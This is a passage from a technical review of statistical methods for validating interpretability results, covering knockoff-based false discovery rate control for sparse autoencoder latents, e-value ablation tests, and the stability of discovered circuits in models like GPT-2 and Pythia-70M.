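The second factor is at most q, because N₋ can't exceed the count in the rule's numerator. For a fixed t, if m null latents have an absolute W of at least t, the coin flips give the first factor an expected value of 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is below 1. The rule chooses t from the data, but as t rises, the first factor never increases on average, whatever its earlier values. Its expected value at the chosen t is therefore also at most 1. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) set out the proof in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*. The FDR is then at most q for any number of prompts.

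### The shortest list the rule can return

The numerator of the ratio is at least 1, so R must be at least 1/q. The shortest non-empty list therefore has 10 latents at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05, provided no latent has a W at or below −t. With one such latent, the minimum doubles. In the example above, the lowest ratio is 0.17, so the rule would keep no latents at q = 0.1.

Knockoff+ at q = 0.1 is therefore a bad fit for a behaviour that depends on only six latents. However strong their effects, the rule returns either nothing or a list with at least four null latents. Luo and colleagues show this problem in a simulation of 200 clinical trials with five drugs each, where 10 of the 1,000 drug effects are real. Knockoffs based on the lasso found far more of the real effects than the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at q = 0.2, but had much lower power than it at q = 0.05.

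A less strict version of the rule omits the 1 in the numerator. It can return shorter lists, but it limits only the expected value of V/(R + 1/q), where V is the number of false selections. For a list of five latents at q = 0.1, the denominator is 15 instead of 5, so the actual false share can be three times as high.

Luo and colleagues' own solution, calibrated knockoffs, retests each latent that the rule left out, using any permitted error the rule didn't use. It never selects fewer latents than ordinary knockoffs, but takes a few times as long. Their main version requires a linear model with normal noise and at least twice as many observations as variables, but they also describe a version for model-X knockoffs.

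Candès and colleagues also propose the conditional randomisation test, which does produce p-values. It repeatedly replaces one latent's activations with new draws from their distribution given the other latents, refits the model each time, and counts how often the synthetic latent looks at least as important as the real one. To reach the Bonferroni threshold for 512 latents at α = 0.1, the test needs at least 5,119 draws per latent, or about 2.6 million model fits in total, compared with one for knockoffs.

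### A test on Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to the 32,768 latents of a public SAE trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The outcome was the sentiment, positive or negative, of each of 4,096 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. Other researchers have used knockoffs to choose a network's inputs, which a later section covers.

A reliable estimate of the covariance matrix requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. He added 0.002 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix for numerical stability, made Gaussian copies with the same d for every latent, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to the 1,024 columns. W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553 and was positive for 332 of the 512 latents. At q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the rule selected 129 latents.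 The formula implies that 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower, which gives a ratio of (1 + 11)/129, or 9.3%.

Enkhbayar draws three conclusions that do not follow from the experiment: that the list has a guaranteed FDR of at most 10%, that about 25% of the highly active latents carry information about sentiment while 75% do not, and that latents with strongly negative W encode misleading patterns.

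### Gaussian copies of activations that are mostly zero

SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest W in the experiment fired on only 5.2% of the inputs. If it always fired with the same strength and was unrelated to the other latents, its Gaussian copy would be negative on about 41% of the inputs and never exactly zero. The copy would be easy to distinguish from the latent, so the swap condition fails. In his abstract, Enkhbayar makes the guarantee conditional on the model-X assumptions, with a normal distribution standing in for the real one. In his list of contributions, he claims that it holds for any distribution. The proof doesn't support this broader claim, because it requires copies drawn from the correct distribution.

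The FDR may still have been at or below 10% even though the swap condition failed. W depends only on the fitted coefficients, and the visible difference between originals and copies may not affect those much. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, used Gaussian copies on HIV data, where each variable records whether a virus has a certain mutation. They measured the FDR for seven drugs, and it was close to or below the 20% target in almost all cases.

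Fan and colleagues also proved that using Gaussian copies of non-normal data controls the FDR as the sample grows, if W depends only on the means and covariances of the data. Correlations and least-squares coefficients qualify, under further conditions on the data and the strength of the effects. The coefficients of a penalised logistic regression also depend on other aspects of the distribution. They suspect that such statistics need copies that match more than the means and covariances, but they leave the question open.

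For least-squares coefficients, the theorem also assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the variables plus noise, which is a serious restriction for latents. Suppose that sentiment depends only on whether latent A fires, not on how strongly. Latent B fires with constant strength on nearly the same sentences as A, with a few random exceptions unrelated to sentiment. B is null, because it adds no information about sentiment once A is known. But whether A fires is not a linear function of how strongly it fires, so a linear model fits better if it gives B a nonzero coefficient too.

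B's Gaussian copy is a linear mixture of the originals plus noise, so it adds nothing to a linear model that already contains them. With enough sentences, B will almost always score higher than its copy and enter the list. A copy that satisfied the swap condition would have the same on-off relationship with A as B has, and would score higher than B half the time. Gaussian copies with a linear probe therefore test whether a latent improves a linear prediction, which even a latent that is null in the conditional sense can do.

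### What the 129 latents can show

Even with perfect copies, Enkhbayar could not claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", because controlling the FDR doesn't limit the proportion of false positives in any single list.

The selected quarter is also not an estimate of how many latents are relevant, because it leaves out any relevant latent whose W is below the threshold. Using more sentences would select more of them. The signs of W suggest a higher figure. At most 180 latents had a negative W, so if the null signs were coin flips, at most about 180 null latents would have had a positive W. Then at least roughly 150 of the 332 latents with a positive W, or 30% of the 512, would be relevant, plus any relevant latents with a negative W. This calculation relies on the same doubtful copies, and the 512 most active latents may not be typical of the other 32,256.

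About half of the null latents should score below their copies, which gives them negative values of W. Enkhbayar describes latents with negative values as "actively misleading" and says that their copies carry more useful signal. The copies can't carry more signal, because he generated them from the activations without using the labels. Any advantage over the originals is luck, and a new set of copies could easily reverse it.

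He also reports that the average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest. Because he used W to select the latents, the ratio was certain to be above 1. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2. The observed ratio is higher, but it doesn't independently confirm the result.

The reported accuracy of 77.4% is hard to interpret because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences, and because he attributes it in one place to a classifier that uses only the selected latents and in another to the model with all 1,024 columns. If the labels were assigned by coin flip and the columns were pure noise, an unpenalised least-squares classifier would still get about 72% of its training sentences right with 1,024 columns, and 57% with 129. The L1 penalty would lower both figures, while using the same sentences to choose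 the 129 columns would raise the 57% figure. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided this problem.

Enkhbayar's activity filter is easier to defend. He chose the 512 latents without looking at the labels, so the choice does not by itself break the guarantee. Ideally, a researcher would rank the latents on separate unlabelled text, because a latent that barely qualifies may have been unusually active on these sentences, and its copy won't have been selected in the same way. The filter does change the hypothesis, since a latent now counts as relevant if it adds information about the label beyond the other 511, even if one of the discarded latents would fully explain its link to the label.

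### Copies that match the activations better

Nobody knows the exact distribution of a network's latents, so every set of copies relies on an estimate. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how much an error in the estimate can raise the FDR. For each null latent they compare the probability of the observed data with its probability after exchanging the latent and its copy, and take the logarithm of the ratio. If this is at most ε for every null latent, apart from a small probability δ, then

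FDR ≤ q × e^ε + δ

With q = 0.1, the limit is 0.11 + δ when ε = 0.1 and 0.165 + δ when ε = 0.5. The theorem assumes that the true and estimated distributions allow the same values, so it doesn't cover Gaussian copies of latents that are often exactly zero.

Even where it applies, the estimate has to be extremely accurate. With 4,096 sentences and 512 latents, guaranteeing an ε of 0.1 by Barber and colleagues' general formula requires the estimated relative probability of any two activation values to be right to within about 0.03%. The requirement is this strict because the bound covers every possible W, including one designed to tell originals from copies. They showed that a bound this general could not be much lower, but errors in the estimate may do far less harm when W uses ordinary lasso coefficients.

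*ARK* (2023), a paper on the same problem, instead proves that the FDR stays under control if the approximate copies are close in value to a set of perfect ones. Fan and colleagues showed that this argument can't work for Gaussian copies of binary variables.

More text improves the estimate, and text is plentiful because recording activations doesn't require labels. For normally distributed data, Barber and colleagues found that the number of unlabelled examples should be much larger than n × k × (ln p)², where n is the number of labelled examples, p is the number of latents and k is the number of non-zero entries in each column of the inverse covariance matrix. With 4,096 labelled sentences, 512 latents and a k of 10, the estimate needs many more than 1.6 million unlabelled sentences.

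The unlabelled text doesn't need to have the same mix of outcomes as the labelled data. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) shows that copies built only from healthy people are still valid in a study of a disease, because a null variable's distribution given the other variables is the same in both groups, and the copies only need to reproduce that distribution. A researcher studying sentiment could build them from negative reviews alone. But extra text only improves the estimate within the chosen type of distribution, so a normal distribution won't produce exact zeros however much text is used to fit it.

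One way to deal with the zeros is to record only whether each latent fired. Candès and colleagues give a general method for such data that draws the copies one at a time, each from its latent's distribution given all the other originals and the copies made so far. If the distributions are right, the copies satisfy the swap condition exactly. Computing these distributions is difficult because 512 latents have 2⁵¹² possible on–off patterns. Fast algorithms exist for data in which each variable depends mainly on its neighbours in a sequence, such as positions along a genome, but latents have no natural order. Recording only firing also discards activation strength, so the test would miss a latent that matters only through how strongly it fires.

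Another option is to train a generative network to produce the copies, a method known as deep knockoffs. It matches higher moments of the data as well as the means and covariances. Barber and colleagues report that it controlled the FDR very well in its developers' experiments, which included heavy-tailed data where Gaussian copies failed. Rarely firing latents also have heavy tails. For SAE latents, the network would need a way to output exact zeros, and the researcher would have to retrain it for each layer and dictionary.

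### Testing groups of latents

Better copies don't help with the two French latents, since any valid copy of one must be nearly identical to it. The researcher can instead group the two and test whether the group adds anything to the latents outside it. The swap condition then applies only to whole groups, so the copies of the two French latents must resemble each other but can be unrelated to the originals. The test regains its power but doesn't show which latent in the group matters. The minimum list length also applies to groups, so at q = 0.1 the rule must select at least ten groups.

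An FDR limit for latents doesn't carry over to groups, as the earlier example of the ten French copies showed. *A generalized e-value feature detection method with FDR control at multiple resolutions* (Yu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that controls the FDR at both levels at once. It scores the groups with knockoffs, and the individual variables with a method that splits the data in two and handles high correlations better. It keeps a variable only if both its own score and its group's score are high enough. In simulations, this had at least as much power as using knockoffs for both. The researcher has to fix the groups in advance.

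### Combining several runs

Enkhbayar generated the copies only once, with one random seed, and different copies can give a noticeably different list from the same sentences. Ren and Barber (2022) solved this in *Derandomized knockoffs* by combining several runs while keeping the limit on the FDR.

Their method uses *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large value counts against the null. Unlike p-values, e-values can simply be averaged, however they depend on each other. In each run, a latent that passes the threshold T gets

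e = p / (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −T)

and every other latent gets zero. (These satisfy a slightly weaker condition than true e-values: their expected values sum to at most p over all the null latents, which is enough for the proof.) The researcher averages each latent's e-values over the runs, finds the largest k for which at least k latents have an average of p/(qk) or more, and keeps those k.

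In Enkhbayar's run, each selected latent would get 512/12 = 42.7, and a list of 129 requires 512/(0.1 × 129) = 39.7, so one run gives the same list as before. But if he averaged many similar runs, a latent would need to be selected in at least 93% of them to stay on a list of that length. Ren and Barber avoid this loss of power by using half the target FDR within each run. Suppose each run at 0.05 selects 100 latents, and four latents have W at or below −T. Each selected latent then gets 512/5 = 102.4. A final list of 100 requires an average of 51.2, so being selected in half the runs is enough.

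Ren and Barber tested the method on HIV data with 1,840 virus samples and 219 mutations, running each procedure 50 times. Ordinary knockoffs selected many of the mutations in some runs but not in others. When each run combined 100 sets of copies, nearly every mutation was selected either almost always or almost never. In simulations with 50 sets of copies, power was similar to that of ordinary knockoffs when effects were strong, and lower when they were weak. The method requires 50 or 100 model fits instead of one, although the language model doesn't have to run again.

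Averaging removes only the randomness of the copies. All the runs use the same sentences, so a list that is stable across runs may still change with new sentences. Averaging also can't correct copies drawn from the wrong distribution. In the earlier example with latents A and B, the null latent B would score higher than its Gaussian copy in nearly every run, and its average e-value would be as high as that of a relevant latent.

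## Testing latents by ablation with e-values

Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about an outcome, not whether the network uses the latent. Ablating the latent and measuring the change in the output tests this more directly, but requires running the network again for every latent. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, poster at the ICML Hypothesis Testing Workshop, 2026) combines ablation with e-values. This limits the FDR however the latents depend on each other, and lets the researcher look at the results during the experiment and stop at any point.

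### Betting that a latent matters

An e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes one way to get an e-value, which it calls "testing by betting". A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each prompt in turn that ablating the latent will hurt the network's answer. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the null is true. The gambler's fortune is therefore an e-value, and a large fortune is evidence against the null.

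For each prompt, let D be the drop in the log-probability of the right answer when the latent is ablated. The researcher runs the same prompt with and without the latent, so differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. The null hypothesis is that the average drop, over the source of the prompts, is no greater than a margin δ. Suppose also that D can never be below −B. After each prompt, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

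1 + λ(D − δ)

where λ, the stake, lies between 0 and 1/(B + δ). The upper limit on λ keeps the wealth from becoming negative. Under the null, D − δ averages zero or less, so the expected value of the factor is at most 1. With B = 1, δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, four prompts might go as follows.

| Drop D | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.36 |

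The sequence of wealth values is an *e-process*, which means that the current value is an e-value whenever the researcher stops, provided the decision to stop used only the results so far. If the null is true, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) uses to build tests for averages. Ordinary p-values lack this guarantee under repeated checking. A researcher who runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after every 100 prompts, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false positive within 1,000 prompts.

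The stake can change from prompt to prompt, but the researcher must set it before seeing the next result. A small stake makes the wealth grow slowly, and a stake of about twice the best value stops it from growing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same kind of betting to put confidence limits on the scores of whole circuits. Its rule starts with a stake of zero and, after each result, moves the stake in the direction that would have earned more.

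### What the bets assume

Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so D may not have one either. A researcher can safely cap large positive drops, since this only lowers the average. Capping large negative drops raises the average and can make a null latent look necessary. Suppose that ablating a latent lowers the log-probability by 0.1 on 95% of prompts but raises it by 5 on the other 5%. The average drop is −0.155, so the network does better on average without the latent. If the researcher replaces every drop below −1 with −1, the average becomes +0.045, and with a margin of zero the gambler's wealth will eventually grow large. Measuring the drop in probability instead of log-probability avoids the problem, because a drop in probability always lies between −1 and 1.

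Asiaee clips his recovery score, the share of the intact model's performance that a patch restores, to between 0 and 1. This works for testing whether a circuit's clipped score is at least 90%, but it would not suit a test of whether a single component has any effect on average. If a component raises the score by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the rest, its average effect is zero, but clipping the negative values to 0 makes the average 0.15.

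Another option is to assume that the ablation effect D is symmetric around zero instead of bounded. Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that exp(λD − λ²D²/2) is then an e-value for any λ. But a null latent's effects may average zero without being symmetric. For example, if D is 0.1 on 90% of prompts and −0.9 on the rest, its average is zero, but the expected factor at λ = 1 is 1.017, which compounds to 5.3 over 100 prompts. The guarantee then no longer holds, although the wealth would still usually fall.

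Each prompt must also be a new, independent draw. Rerunning the same prompts adds no evidence, because the network gives the same outputs and the gambler would already know the results.

The test so far detects only latents whose removal hurts. To detect effects in either direction, the researcher can add a second gambler who bets that ablation helps, and average the two gamblers' fortunes. The average is an e-value for the null hypothesis that the mean effect lies within δ of zero.

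### From one latent to many

A researcher can select from p candidate latents at a target FDR of q with the *e-BH rule* of Wang and Ramdas, which Ren and Barber applied to averaged knockoff runs. The rule keeps the k latents with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least p/(qk). This is the same as running Benjamini–Hochberg on the reciprocals of the e-values, and it needs no correction for dependence among them.

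The proof is short. Let R be the length of the list. Every latent j on it has an e-value eⱼ of at least p/(qR), so 1/R is at most q × eⱼ/p. Each null latent on the list adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Adding these up gives

V/R ≤ (q/p) × (sum of the e-values of all null latents)

Each null e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most p of them, so the FDR is at most q. This bound holds even though all the latents are tested on the same prompts and some rarely fire together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are dependent.

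For 89 candidates at a level of 0.05, as in Khera's experiment, p/q is 1,780.

| Latents kept | Smallest e-value required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 |
| 2 | 890 |
| 6 | 297 |
| 7 | 254 |
| 89 | 20 |

The rule can return a single latent if the evidence for it is strong enough, which knockoff+ cannot do at this level.

Wealth grows exponentially, so the number of prompts needed to reach these thresholds depends on their logarithm. Suppose a latent's average drop exceeds the margin by a fifth of the drop's standard deviation. With the best stake, wealth typically grows by about 1.9% per prompt, reaching 297 after about 300 prompts and 1,780 after about 390. Having to find a good stake along the way would increase both prompt counts.

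An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed number of prompts would need only about 180 prompts for an even chance of reaching the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for six selections. If the researcher wants a guarantee under any dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction raises this to about 260. So most of the extra prompts that e-values need here are due to assuming nothing about dependence, and the rest are due to letting the researcher stop early.

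The proof's bound on the FDR is also loose, because it counts the e-values of null latents that are not selected and any amount by which an e-value exceeds its threshold. The actual FDR is therefore usually well below q. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, recover some of the lost power with a rule called closed e-BH, which checks averages over sets of e-values and never selects fewer units than e-BH. With e-values of 60, 39 and 11 and a level of 0.05, e-BH keeps two units and closed e-BH keeps all three. (Xu and colleagues say that e-BH keeps one, but 39 is above the threshold of 30 for keeping two.) The gain could be small when selecting six latents out of 89. If the other 83 e-values were all zero, closed e-BH would allow the smallest of the six to be as low as 280 instead of 297, but the six would still have to average at least 297.

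If each null e-value has an expected value of at most 1 + ε, the FDR is at most q(1 + ε), so small errors in the e-values raise the limit only slightly. However, ε is the error in the final e-value, and errors in the individual bets compound across prompts. If each prompt's factor has an expected value of 1.001, the final e-value has an expected value of 1.65 after 500 prompts, which raises a 5% limit on the FDR to 8.2%.

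### Stopping, and looking back

When a researcher tests many latents, the decision to stop usually depends on all of them, for example when the researcher waits until the list has five entries. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, showed that this can break the guarantee, because one latent's results may contain information about another's future results. Suppose a researcher tests latent A on 500 prompts, then starts latent B on the same prompts in the same order. A's results show which prompts are easily disrupted, so the researcher could stop B just before a run of unfavourable ones. This problem does not arise if the prompts are independent and the researcher tests all the latents on each new prompt before drawing the next.

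The researcher can also stop testing latents at different times. There is little point in continuing to ablate a latent whose wealth has fallen to 0.01, and testing can also stop for one whose wealth has reached 5,000. Stopping in either case saves runs, and the FDR limit still holds as long as the decision to stop uses only past results.

A researcher testing several latents can't use each one's highest past wealth. This is allowed for a single latent, because Ville's inequality covers the maximum. For several, *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives an example with two null hypotheses in which the FDR rises to about 1.08 times the target. The researcher therefore uses current wealth, which can fall, so a latent on the list after 500 prompts can drop off it after 1,000.

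Tavyrikov and colleagues show how to prevent this by shrinking the maximum M before applying e-BH. One of their formulas replaces M with (M − 1 − ln M)/(ln M)². For a latent to be one of six kept out of 89, its wealth must then have reached about 32,000 at some point, instead of 297. That takes roughly 80% more prompts, which is a large increase just to avoid ever losing a selection.

### Khera's results

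Khera built an e-process for each latent from paired ablations and applied e-BH at level 0.05. On a synthetic task where the necessary features were known, the procedure made no false selections in ten runs with different random seeds. It found features in proportion to the size of their effects.

The lack of errors is expected from such a cautious rule, but ten runs are a weak check of a 5% limit. If each run had a 10% chance of producing an entirely false list and otherwise made no errors, the FDR would be 10%, but there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no errors in ten runs.

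The other experiment used public SAEs for GPT-2 Small and the indirect object identification task, which consists of the sentences about Mary and John. Khera's procedure selected six of 89 candidate latents, while Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data. Under the e-BH rule, the sixth-largest e-value must have been at least 297 and the seventh below 254.

Khera reports that five of the six latents have published interpretations that fit the task. This is weaker evidence if many of the other 83 candidates also have such interpretations, perhaps because the researcher picked latents active on the task. If 60% of all the candidates had them, six latents drawn at random would include at least five with fitting interpretations 23% of the time.

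The comparison with knockoffs is hard to interpret because the abstract gives a level of 0.05 for the e-values but none for the knockoffs. If Khera used knockoff+ at 0.05 too, its minimum list length could explain the empty result, since it can return a list of six only at a level of about 0.17 or higher. The less strict version of the rule can return shorter lists, so an empty result from it would have another cause, such as near-copies among the latents or badly fitting Gaussian copies.

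The two methods also test different null hypotheses. A latent that largely duplicates another can have a large ablation effect but add almost no information about the outcome. Finding six latents with one method and none with the other is therefore not a contradiction, and it doesn't show that e-values have more power.

A fairer test of power would be to compute p-values from the same ablations and apply Benjamini–Hochberg or Benjamini–Yekutieli to them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It surveys 3.9 million latents in six models, zero-ablates those that respond to a single vocabulary item, and uses Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which ablations lower the model's output score. Running e-BH on the same measurements would show how many fewer latents it selects in exchange for its stronger guarantee.

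In a paper that appeared the same month as Khera's poster, Asiaee used a Bonferroni correction when comparing many components and named FDR control with e-values as the next step.

### The number of runs and the choice of candidates

Each prompt needs only one intact run for all the latents, but a separate ablated run for each latent. With 89 candidates and 300 prompts, that is 26,700 ablated runs, which is easy for a model as small as GPT-2. Testing a whole dictionary of 24,576 latents would raise the e-value needed for six selections to 81,920. The latent in the earlier example would then need about 590 prompts instead of 300. Using that many prompts for every latent would take 14.5 million ablated runs, an increase that comes almost entirely from the number of latents.

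A researcher will therefore usually test a shortlist, and the way it is chosen affects the guarantee. If the researcher runs ablations on the whole dictionary and then keeps the 89 latents that look best, e-BH with p = 89 is invalid. Wang and Ramdas correct for any method of shortlisting by multiplying the target level by the share of candidates that remain. For 89 latents out of 24,576, this lowers 0.05 to 0.00018 and puts the threshold for six selections back at 81,920, so shortlisting from the same results gains nothing.

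Choosing the shortlist on prompts not used for testing avoids the correction. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring its latents and 20% for testing the effects of ablating them. Gradient-based attribution is a better score than correlation for choosing latents to test by ablation. The FDR limit then applies to the shortlist and does not limit how many relevant latents the researcher left off it.

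### Latents that rarely fire

On a prompt where the latent doesn't fire, the researcher can skip the zero-ablation run and record a drop of zero. The wealth is then multiplied by 1 − λδ, so it stays the same if the margin δ is zero and falls if δ is positive.

If a latent fires on 2% of prompts and lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.5 each time, it fires about ten times in 500 prompts. With a margin of zero and the largest permitted stake of 1, its wealth grows by half at each firing and reaches only 58. It would need 15 firings, or about 750 prompts, to pass 297. With a margin of 0.02, the latent is null by definition, because its average drop over all prompts is 0.01.

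The researcher can instead test each latent only on prompts where it fires, using the intact run to find those prompts before any ablation. Detecting a rare latent then takes far fewer ablated runs. However, the null hypothesis is now about the latent's average effect when it is active, so the selected list may include latents that matter on very few inputs.

### When the ablation itself causes the damage

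An ablation can hurt the output by pushing activations outside their normal range, in which case the result doesn't reflect the latent's normal role. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, setting an attention head's output to zero cut the activity of one SAE latent by 57%, but replacing that output with its average raised the latent's activity by 7%. Whether the head seemed to drive the latent therefore depended on the type of ablation.

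Sparse latents are often zero, so zero-ablation is less drastic for a latent than for an attention head. But the latents that normally fire alongside it stay on, and that combination may never occur in real text. The choice of what to remove also matters. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* subtracts only the latent's own contribution. An earlier version of the experiment erased everything along the latent's dictionary direction, including contributions from other latents.

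In the same study, each latent has three control latents with similar average activation. In an e-process, the researcher can ablate the latent and one control on the same prompt and bet on the difference between the two drops, which cancels any damage common to both. The null hypothesis is that removing the latent does no more damage than removing a comparable one. Using a control doubles the number of ablated runs. It also lowers the allowed stake, because a difference between two drops has a wider range than a single drop.

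A latent can also fail the test because a backup takes over when the latent is removed, as in the GPT-2 circuit described earlier. More prompts won't help then, because the true average effect of ablating the latent alone is close to zero. Guo and colleagues note that validating a latent by ablation does not test its attribution. A researcher who plans to steer with the six latents that passed would therefore have to run the bets again with steering as the edit.

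## How many edges survive when a circuit is found again

Researchers usually find a circuit using a single set of prompts, so they don't know how many of its edges they would have kept with other prompts. The most direct way to find out is to repeat the search and compare the circuits.

### Repeating the search

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts. They computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small by patching every edge on every prompt. They used two tasks, indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" sentences) and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. With the approximate scores from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

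Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation, but not enough to reliably rank edges with similar scores. Suppose two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the researcher averages over 100 prompts. If each edge's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean and the errors are independent, the weaker edge ranks first about 23% of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, it ranks first about 36% of the time.

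Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples with replacement, each as large as the original dataset, and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap in edges between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the index was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases.

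These averages cover different sets of cases. The paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement, in which the model picks the verb form that matches a noun. GPT-2's circuit for that task had a single edge, which reappeared every time, so the other two averages each include a score of 1.00 for it. On the five combinations of model and task common to all three experiments, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

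Bootstrap samples gave less overlap than new datasets, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The bootstrap circuits also matched the full model less well. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the amount of data or the size of the circuits, so the low bootstrap overlap may overstate how much circuits depend on the sample.

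### A bar that depends on the size of the circuit

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. How strict this threshold is depends on the number of edges. If two circuits have m edges each, and k edges in each are missing from the other, the index is (m − k)/(m + k).

| Edges in each circuit | Index with one edge swapped | Most swaps that keep the index above 0.8 |
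|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.996 | 55 |

Many of the circuits in the study were very small. With the default settings, the circuits for indirect object identification in the two Llama models had seven edges each, so swapping a single edge lowers the index to 0.75. For very large circuits, the index can be high by chance. Two random selections of 90% of all edges have an index of about 0.82, so they would pass.

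The index also falls when circuits differ in size, even if the same edges matter most in both. In Llama-3.2-1B, the default scoring method gave a circuit of seven edges, and one variant gave a circuit of 448. The larger circuit contained all seven edges, but the index was 0.016.

Selection frequencies for individual edges are more informative. Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small. The model has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Only 464 of these edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Such frequencies show which edges' inclusion depends on the researcher's choices, but unlike stability selection, they don't bound the expected number of false selections, E[V].

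### Filtering edges by bootstrap

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* describes a way to remove unstable edges before building the circuit. The method uses the sign of each edge's EAP-IG score, which is positive for edges that help the model's performance and negative for edges that hurt it. Across ten samples of the data, the score changed sign for 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification and 6.5% of the edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

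The filter computes each edge's score on ten bootstrap samples. It keeps the edge if the following interval lies entirely on one side of a fixed threshold, where σ is the standard deviation of the ten scores:

mean ± 1.96 × σ/√10

This interval is too narrow. Each of the ten scores is an average over a full-sized sample of prompts, so σ by itself estimates the uncertainty in the edge's average score. A 95% interval for the true score would be roughly the mean ± 1.96σ, about three times as wide. The narrower interval shows only how precisely ten bootstrap runs estimate the edge's average score on the prompts they resample, and that average is almost never exactly zero.

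Adding runs therefore weakens the filter, no matter how few prompts there are. If the threshold is zero and the errors are normal, an edge with a true average score of zero passes about 57% of the time with ten runs, 85% with 100 and 95% with 1,000. With the wider interval and many runs, it would pass about 5% of the time. Without a correction for multiple testing, even that rate would let through about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 Small if every edge had a true average score of zero.

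The filter improved one of the benchmark's two measures. On validation data, it raised the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (higher is better) in all six combinations of model and task. But it worsened the second measure, the area between that curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1 (lower is better), in four of the six. For Qwen-2.5 on indirect object identification, this second area rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

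The two measures can disagree because a circuit can outperform the model by leaving out edges that hurt performance. Most scores on the first measure were well above 1, so a higher score often meant a circuit less like the model. The researchers combined the filter with an optimiser that picks the connected set of edges with the highest total score. On test data, this combination beat the standard greedy method on the first measure in four of six cases, but the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Anyone using the method still has to choose how many of the remaining edges to keep.

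### Certifying that a unit stays in the circuit

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) aim to guarantee that small changes to the dataset won't change the circuit. Their procedure works with any discovery method and with either neurons or edges.

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability d, and run the discovery method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the method picks each unit.
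3. Label a unit "in" if the method picks it on more than a share τ of subsamples, "out" if it leaves the unit out of more than τ, and "abstain" otherwise.
4. Build the circuit from the units labelled "in".

The share in step 3 is the share of all possible subsamples, so the researcher uses a statistical test to decide whether the 1,000 votes are enough evidence that the share exceeds τ. Repeating the search adds little computing time if the researcher stores each example's scores. For an image network, 1,000 subsamples took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary search.

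The certificate covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln d, rounded down

If someone replaces one image, the subsamples that leave it out don't change. These make up a share d of the total. Only the remaining 1 − d can give a different vote, so a unit's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − d. With r edits, it can fall by at most 1 − dʳ. A unit that starts above τ therefore keeps a majority if τ − (1 − dʳ) is at least 0.5, which rearranges to the formula.

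For images, Anani and colleagues used d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives ln 0.55 / ln 0.6 = 1.17, so the certificate covers one edit. The unit's share is still at least 0.55 after one edit, but could be as low as 0.31 after two.

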